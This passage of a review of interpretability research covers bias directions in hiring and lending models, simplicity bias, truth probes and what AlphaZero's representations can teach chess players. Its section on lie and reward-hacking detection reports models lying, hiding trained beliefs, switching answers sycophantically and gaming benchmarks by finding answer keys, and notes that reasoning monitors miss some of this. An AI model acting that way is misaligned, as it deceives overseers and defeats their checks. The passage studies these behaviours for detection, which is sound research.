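Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These increases start from a low base, since the models barely responded even to qualifications before post-training and so could hardly have shown strong preferences of any kind.

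Wang and colleagues measured how post-training changed each group's effect on the decision at every layer of the model Olmo-3-32B. The changes were close to zero in the early layers. By the last layer they were +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability, where positive values favour the group. This only roughly fits the hiring decisions, since the average over all layers was positive for disability too (+0.049). Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data are one cause, because the safety-related part of Olmo 3's post-training data contains less material supporting equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. They did not retrain the model on different data to test this.

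### Equal decisions with unequal activations

Researchers have also found demographic directions in models whose decisions appear fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with names suggesting a Black applicant and 27.27% of those with names suggesting a White applicant. Yet the length of the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

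To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activations. Adding it at 40 times its natural size in some middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for White-named applicants into rejections. Shifting the activations for approved Black-named applicants in the opposite direction had little effect. The asymmetry reversed in Qwen2.5 14B, and steering did not reliably change decisions in Llama 3.1 8B.

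These edits are far outside the model's normal range. The natural difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, while the strongest edit was about 40%. Adding the difference once would move the average White-named activation to the average Black-named one, and the model treats real applications from those two groups almost equally. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number produced smaller edits. A control vector of equal length would be more convincing. Edits in the opposite direction had no effect, which is some evidence that the rejections were not simply due to the edits disrupting the model.

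They also had another language model search for instructions that would make Gemma discriminate without mentioning race. In the most successful of four searches, approval rates were 37.6% for White-named applicants and 10.0% for Black-named ones. In the least successful, they were 19.6% and 17.8%. The two largest gaps are less surprising because they came from instructions to consider the applicant's name. Still, a model that passes a test for discrimination with one prompt can clearly fail it with another.

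Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured something closer to a stereotype. They computed an expertise direction by subtracting the average activation for statements by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from the average for statements by experts. They then asked three models questions from 20 professions, added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" or "I'm low income", and measured how far the activation lay along this direction. The reading level of the models' answers differed with the user's income but hardly with race or gender. The paper's text reports differences along the expertise direction for race and gender as well, although the caption of its main chart reports no significant ones.

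The competence direction affects hiring decisions. Steering Gemma 2 2B one way along it raised the hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Demographic groups also differed in their positions along the direction, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so the direction may not represent competence in the same way in every model.

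### The preference for simple solutions

Suppose we train a network to tell swans from bears. It could use the animal's shape, its colour or the background, and if every swan in the training pictures is on water and no bear is, all three work equally well. Which cue it uses matters when it has to classify a swan on grass. Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency to rely on the simplest cue.

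In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built datasets that let them control the complexity of each cue. In one dataset, a single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes. Several other coordinates separated them just as well, but along each of these the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed several thresholds. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on this data, then shuffled some coordinates between test examples to see which ones the networks relied on.

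Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the AUROC to 0.5, the same as guessing, while shuffling all the complex coordinates left it at 1.0. The networks had used none of the complex cues, and adding more of them didn't change this. The preferred cue doesn't have to be linear. Given coordinates with five and seven bands, the networks used only the coordinate with five. Shah and colleagues report a similarly extreme preference for the simpler cue, the digit, in images that combined a handwritten digit with a colour photograph.

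*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a result of this kind. Its data have one linearly separable coordinate, x1, which is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other, with γ at least 1. No other coordinate is linearly separable, but at least one separates the classes with a more complicated boundary. For example, one class might be at 0 and the other at −1 and 1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent.

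For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they proved that if training converges, and under some technical conditions, the output becomes

f(x) = c·[ReLU(1 + γx1) − ReLU(1 − γx1)]

where c is a positive constant. The other coordinates have disappeared from the formula, however many there are. The reason is that training in this setting maximises the margin, the lowest score the network gives to the correct side for any example, while the overall size of the weights stays fixed. The network gets the largest margin by spending all its weight on x1.

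Morwani and colleagues also offer a test for real data, where nobody has a list of the cues. They look for a small subspace of the inputs that almost completely determines the network's output. Combining one picture's component in that subspace with the rest of another picture should give the same output as the first picture. If a new network can classify accurately using only the part of each picture outside the subspace, the original network ignored useful information. They found this pattern on three image datasets, including one of waterbirds and landbirds. Training a second network on what the first had ignored, and combining the two, made classification more robust to noise.

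The theorem requires a linearly separable cue, but Tsoy and Konstantinov proved a related result without one in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024). If the initial weights are small, the units that matter early in training cluster around a few directions, which do not depend on how many units the network has. For data that resemble exclusive-or, the bias grows stronger late in training. This second result depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, which they checked by experiment. Their image experiments supported the idea that networks trained to a very low loss are harder to adapt to new tasks.

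Simplicity bias can also lead to social bias. A biased dataset may contain a simple cue, such as an applicant's name, that predicts past decisions as well as a careful reading of the application would. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks could perform unequally across groups even when each group had the same number of examples and there was no obvious shortcut, simply because one group's examples were more complex for the network to learn. Balancing the number of photographs of each group may therefore not equalise a classifier's accuracy across groups.

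### The easiest structure to find

In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the networks could ignore the complex cues because a simple one was enough. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network that needed both. From a list of binary inputs, it had to give two separate yes-or-no answers, one that depended on the inputs in a simple, linear way and one that depended on them in a highly nonlinear way. The network learned to give both answers perfectly, including on new examples.

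In the last hidden layer, both answers must be linearly separable, as in any accurate classifier. But the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance in the activations, and the hard one only about 5%. Most individual units responded to the easy answer, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

The amount of variance an answer accounts for in a layer doesn't show how much the network relies on it. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the answer to an easy yes-or-no question, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the answer to a hard one. The easy answer accounts for nine times as much variance, but a flat surface separates yes from no perfectly for both questions, and the next layer can make up for the difference in size by giving the second unit three times the weight.

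Lampinen and colleagues identify two main causes. First, networks tend to learn simple concepts earlier, and concepts learned earlier take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard answer first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear function in several ways that produce different activations. The exclusive-or network in the first section sends (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point. A network with the hidden units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) also solves the problem, but it merges (0,0) and (1,1) instead. Each network merges two inputs that the other keeps separate, so neither set of activations can be computed from the other. When a large network mixes several such solutions, the variance due to the hard answer is spread over many directions.

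Apart from the effect of complexity, concepts took up more of the variance if they were more common in the training data or came at certain positions in a sequence. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers.

The effect can mislead researchers who compare networks. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then checks whether another network has the same pattern of similarities. By this measure, a network that computed both answers looked very similar to one that computed only the easy answer, and very different from one that computed only the hard answer. Networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

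Methods that search for structure without labels are especially biased towards features with high variance. Principal component analysis, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find their gender direction, selects the directions with the most variance. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the first few components showed clear clusters for the easy answer but little sign of the hard one. A linear probe could read the hard answer perfectly from the same layer, but only if a researcher had thought to look for it. Sparse autoencoders have a similar bias because they minimise squared error, which falls more when they reconstruct a high-variance concept.

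## Can a linear probe tell what a model takes to be true?

Many researchers have used linear probes to look for the concept of truth in language models. A model may output a falsehood because it never learned the fact, or because it is repeating a common misconception, agreeing with a user or playing a character. If its activations separate true statements from false ones, a probe might be able to distinguish these cases. Most of this work builds on two methods, only one of which needs labelled statements.

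### Probes trained on labelled statements

For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark collected simple, uncontroversial statements and labelled each one true or false. They had 1,496 statements about cities (such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan"), 354 about Spanish translations, thousands of comparisons between numbers, and negated versions of the city and translation statements. They ran each statement through LLaMA-13B and recorded the layer 13 activation at the final full stop, because swapping activations between runs had suggested that the model represents a statement's truth value there.

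Their truth direction was the mean activation of true statements minus the mean activation of false ones. This difference of means can misplace points that a trained probe would classify correctly, but Marks and Tegmark argue that it can still be a better guide to how the model represents the concept. Suppose true statements have the activations (0, −2), (1, 0) and (2, 2), and the matching false ones have (−2, −2), (−1, 0) and (0, 2). The score 2·x1 − x2 is 2 for every true statement and −2 for every false one, so a trained probe would have weights proportional to (2, −1). Although these weights classify better than the difference of means, which is (2, 0), the difference of means is the right vector to add to a false statement's activation to get that of its true counterpart.

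Probes trained only on number comparisons labelled at least 92% of the translation statements correctly. To check that the probes weren't just detecting plausible text, Marks and Tegmark trained others to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these generally did poorly at telling true statements from false ones. A model can give a false statement a higher probability than a true one, as LLaMA-13B does with "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" and "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

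They also tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They gave the model a list of translations, each marked TRUE or FALSE, and left the last mark for the model to fill in. Then they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the last statement, or subtracted it. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse:

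| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, trained probe | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| City statements, difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| City statements and their negations, difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Impressively, a direction derived from statements about cities can reverse judgements about Spanish. Marks and Tegmark stress that the effects in the last row are smaller, but that direction, derived from text with no factual content, still had about 60% of the full effect, so a large effect in this test is not specific to truth. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using uncontroversial statements.

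### Contrast-consistent search

If we want to use a probe on questions that people can't answer, we can't rely on people to label the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) replaced labels with the logical fact that a clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they made one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation, so that a probe could not simply detect the last word.

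The probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets that condition, but the second term, the confidence loss, is then 0.25. Always outputting 0 removes the confidence loss but gives a consistency loss of 1. Both terms are small only if one probability is near 1 and the other near 0. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5.

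Swapping every "true" with "false" leaves the loss unchanged, so the search finds two groups of answers without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which required a small amount of information from the labels.

Over ten datasets and five models, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Another test put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method was designed for cases like this, where the activations still separate right answers from wrong ones after the output has become less reliable.

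However, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the objection that truth is not the only property that satisfies the loss. If each question comes with an invented person's opinion, exactly one of the two answers agrees with that person, so a probe that detects agreement is perfectly consistent and confident. Cover's theorem also implies that when a layer has more dimensions than there are texts, some direction will bring the loss close to zero even for random answers. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth. The method relies on truth being more prominent in the activations than the other properties that satisfy the loss.

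### Negation and other kinds of statement

Negation was also an early difficulty for probes trained with labels. In LLaMA-13B, the step from false to true for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the same step for their negations (an abstraction score near 0). Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that the model represents truth alongside other properties that correlate with it in one dataset but not in another. One such property might be whether two names are associated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair associated names, but only the first is true. If truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and association adds (0, 1), the step from false to true is (1, 1) for ordinary statements and (1, −1) for negated ones, and these are perpendicular. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the association and leaves (1, 0). This would explain why directions trained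 on both kinds transferred better and had larger effects on the output.

The balance between the two parts changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and after that the second explained more. Probing only layer 7 would have suggested that the model had no general representation of truth.

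How well a probe works depends on the model as well as the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on ordinary statements also worked on negated ones, using six topics and models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. They found that only some models had a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models had better ones.

Linear probes have more trouble with statements that require calculation or counting than with negated statements. Poulis and colleagues tested sums with up to three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. True and false versions became separable only in later layers, and the directions separating them were less stable from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has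 to recall facts. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model switched from its first answer to the one preferred by a user who claimed expertise. There the AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Transfer to these lies was better in the base models, with an AUROC of 0.74 for the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training and 0.62 after.

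The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this case, because such statements broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked literal truth should therefore have scored near 0, and one that tracked whether the model was doing as expected should have scored near 1. These probes apparently tracked neither consistently.

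A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones, and that training on a single domain fails to isolate the general ones. But a probe can work across domains even if the model has nothing that corresponds to truth in general. If the model represents truth along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another, a probe with the weights (1, 1) can read both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and their steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with it. Most domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

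They could also predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer. For two probes with weights a and b, they calculated

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement is less surprising than it sounds, because this formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If b was trained on the test domain and is nearly always right there, any probe whose scores agree with b's must also do well. The result is a good reason to distrust ordinary cosines between probes, but it doesn't explain why some kinds of truth share a direction.

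### Characters with false beliefs

Most of these tests measure whether a probe agrees with the facts. Testing whether it tracks what the model takes to be true requires cases where the model's apparent beliefs change but the facts don't. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41–89% of that era's false beliefs true, up from 3–6%, and truth probe readings also shifted towards "true".

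Little of the persona's effect on the models' answers depended on the representation of truth that a probe could read. When Ghosh erased the truth directions, the effect shrank by only 0–13%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with those answers, but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

This is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's interventions, which showed that adding a truth direction can change an answer. Ghosh instead tested whether the direction was responsible for a change that had already happened. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. Because the study used only linear probes, the answers may still depend on truth in some nonlinear form.

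*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) measured how far role-play moves such readings. For each of 15 historical characters, it compared false statements that the character would have believed (for Darwin, that light travels through an aether) with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The readings shifted slightly in favour of the believed statements for all 15 characters. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character raised the reading for believed falsehoods by 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The reading was therefore about 0.38 before the training, already above the average for false statements, which suggests that the topic or the chat format also affects it.

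The model's behaviour also changed only partly. When challenged, it defended 14.2% of the character's false beliefs and 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. Training on bad medical advice, which is known to make models misbehave far outside medicine, had a larger effect. It raised the probe's reading for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the falsehoods when challenged. Across individual statements, the character models were more likely to defend those with higher readings, though the correlation was only 0.21.

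A high reading therefore shows only that, along one direction, in one layer and with one kind of prompt, the statement's activation resembles those of statements that somebody labelled true. Saying that the model believes the statement is a stronger claim. We would expect a model that believes something to act on it, reason from it and keep to it under pressure, and a probe measures none of these. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes experiments that tested both probe readings and behaviour. A model trained to accept false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, kept to them through direct challenges and long reasoning, while models that had only been told the facts in a prompt gave them up. Behavioural evidence of this kind and a probe together make a much better case for belief than a probe alone.

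Even the narrow conclusion may not hold across personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represented traits such as assertiveness differently depending on the character they were playing. This suggests that probes built on the standard assistant persona may work less well as a model moves away from it.

### The liar paradox

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no model can have a perfect truth probe. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all of its own sentences. For example, a probe that outputs TRUE or FALSE must be wrong about the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If it outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 gives the liar sentence, "This sentence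 is not true", a consistent score of 0.5, but "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" then leads to the same contradiction.

The argument is sound, but it implies very little about ordinary factual statements. It shows that every probe must be wrong about at least one sentence, but the sentence it constructs is about the probe itself. A probe could in principle be right about every sentence of the form "The city of X is in Y" without contradiction, because none of them mentions the probe. The argument also doesn't depend on directions or neural networks. It applies equally to nonlinear probes, as Jansma says, and to a human fact-checker faced with "The fact-checker will mark this sentence false."

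The paradox also concerns truth, not what a model takes to be true. Suppose a probe perfectly reports a model's beliefs and outputs FALSE for the paradoxical sentence. The sentence is then true and the model is wrong about it, but the probe has reported the model's belief correctly, so there is no paradox.

Jansma tried the idea on a small Qwen3.5-4B probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary sentences, and its only errors there were in arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It correctly scored harmless self-reference, such as "This sentence is written in English", but gave erratic scores to paradoxical sentences. The arithmetic errors are more worrying in practice than the paradox, and they agree with what Poulis and colleagues found about statements that need calculation.

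### Detecting lies and reward hacking

A probe that detects deception may be enough for an overseer, even if it can't identify truth in general. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. A detector that read the models' written reasoning stayed at 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

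Reward hacking is a more specific target for a probe. A model reward hacks when it games its score instead of doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. These rates depend on a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution against instructions.

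Goodfire took a difference of means from simple, synthetic examples of code and found that the resulting direction was active when models hacked real tasks. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most. They found passages about computers designed to do well only on speed tests, and about a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss, and work well beyond their training data. Running a probe takes much less compute than running a second language model that reads everything the first one writes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions.

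The passages are good evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but they describe cheating by others. A model that reads about an exploit, or considers one and rejects it, might activate the same direction. How much these false alarms matter depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. If half of 10,000 attempts are hacks, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones. If only 1% are hacks, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A probe that works well on today's models could therefore become much less useful if developers make reward hacking rare.

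## Can people learn from what a network has represented?

Researchers already had the concepts of truth, gender and reward hacking before they looked for them in a network. But a network that plays a game better than any person may also represent ideas that nobody has thought of. Most work on extracting such ideas has used chess and AlphaZero, because centuries of recorded games show what people already know, and a new idea is easier to check in chess than in science or medicine.

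### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The network starts with random weights and learns only from games that AlphaZero plays against itself.

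McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network comes to represent the concepts that chess players use. They defined each concept as a function that computes a number from a position, such as one that indicates whether a player still has both bishops. Some of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They fitted linear probes for each concept on up to 100,000 positions from human games, repeating this for each of the network's 20 blocks and at many points in a training run of a million steps.

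Many concepts followed the same pattern. Probes did poorly on the raw position and on the untrained network, which suggests the probes were not computing the concepts themselves. Accuracy stayed low in every block until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly across roughly the first ten blocks and levelled off in later blocks.

To see which concepts were related to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, McGrath and colleagues also predicted v from the concepts:

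v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

Here c lists the values of the concepts, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights w, together with the network's preferred opening moves, give a rough timeline:

| Training steps | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to predict v |
| 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility began to predict v, and mattered much more from 32,000 steps |
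| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves replaced nearly random ones |
| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces came close to those that chess players use |

These results are correlations because, unlike the Othello experiments, the study did not edit activations to test whether the network uses the concepts. But Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, gave a similar account after studying games between versions of AlphaZero, before he saw the other results. The version from 16,000 training steps misjudged the value of pieces and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. After that, the main improvement he saw was in judging attacks on the king.

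AlphaZero's preferences can also depend on the training run. After the first five moves of the Ruy Lopez opening, many strong players consider two of Black's replies equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. Someone who learns from a single network may therefore pick up a strong preference that is an accident of its training.

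Human concepts explained less about the later blocks. McGrath and colleagues searched the activations for patterns without using labels, and could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). Concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". This could mean that the deeper layers contain ideas unknown to people, but concepts also become harder to read near the output of language models, perhaps because the last layers specialise in choosing the output.

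### Searching for concepts without labels

A probe needs labelled examples, but people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's choices instead of labels.

They began with two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker. They kept only positions where the two versions preferred different moves, since these were more likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late.

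For each position, the search produces a chosen line of play and other lines that AlphaZero rates clearly lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. Schut and colleagues then looked for a concept vector v as follows:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it tends to make most of them zero. Reversing the inequality can find something that the chosen line avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

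Suppose a layer has three units, and the chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (1, 0, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 0) after two moves. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose also that the chosen line must score at least 1 higher after each move. The first difference then requires the first entry of v to be at least 1. The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies both conditions, so it is the solution.

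Finding such a vector proves very little. The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 units each, and one position supplies far fewer inequalities, so some vector will fit almost any choice of lines, as with the probes in Cover's theorem. Because that vector may describe nothing beyond the one position, the method depends on the steps that follow.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They collected prototypes, other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from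 AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level on the concept that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. But they also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the prototypes were good training material in general, and only part of the improvement was specific to the concept.

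The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. For each set, they used singular value decomposition to find a list of perpendicular directions that describe the activations. They then measured how well the first k directions from each list could reconstruct v:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero directions)

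The second filter kept a concept only if this value was positive for every k tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

In one of the two layers, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and positions from human games spanned 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but does not show that any particular concept is new to people. The novelty test may also favour AlphaZero's directions, because the concept vectors came from positions in its games. And grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

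### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, a third of them repeats from the first phase.

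| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gave the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still lists an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's figure. Overall, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

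For one concept, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreats to e3. White takes two moves to reach e3 this way, but the pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king. In the line that AlphaZero calculated, White soon gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and still has the better position. If the pawn were not on h6, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king.

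Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain, often by improving the position of White's pieces. They admit it is not obvious why these examples form a single concept. The grandmaster called one of the ideas "useful" but "not natural".

The preprint also describes a concept that was not learned, that of valuing space over material. Its examples include puzzles with the pawn moves g4 and a4. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, it is hard to tell whether a concept is too difficult or the player was unlucky. If the lesson always raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 50%, about a third of concepts would still show no improvement. In the study, 8 of the 13 concepts showed an improvement, 3 no change and 2 a decline, so the results are compatible with every concept being equally learnable.

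### Did the concepts cause the improvement?

Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. If 8 results are positive, 3 are zero, 2 are negative and the total is 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The improvement could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. A sign test, which compares only the number of improvements (8) with the number of declines (2), gives a p-value of about 0.11.

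The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, a grandmaster might simply start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas. The final puzzles could also have been easier by chance, since randomly assigning puzzles to the two tests does not reliably balance such small sets.

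The scoring has a similar weakness, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The researchers ignored lines that AlphaZero rated almost equally, which should reduce arbitrary answers, but those ratings came from AlphaZero too. A human player may also have good reasons to choose a different move, such as steering toward positions that a particular opponent handles badly, whereas AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent will play as well as possible.

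The grandmasters saw only puzzles and solutions. The concept vectors were used to select and group the puzzles. To show that people learned from AlphaZero's representation and not just from its moves, a study would need a control group given equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles chosen without the vectors. It could also teach each player one concept and test them on two, to see whether the improvement was specific to the concept taught. A strong independent chess program could measure how much worse each player's move was than the best one, so that good alternatives would get partial credit.

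Such a study would have to be much larger. Suppose the lesson raises scores from 25% to 47%, and half of that gain comes from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The control group would then reach 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups, the study would need about 26 players per group solving 12 final puzzles each, or about 310 puzzles per group, even if we treat every puzzle as independent. Most of those players would have to be weaker than world champions, and Schut and colleagues suspect that weaker players might need a different kind of teaching.

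### Learning from moves alone

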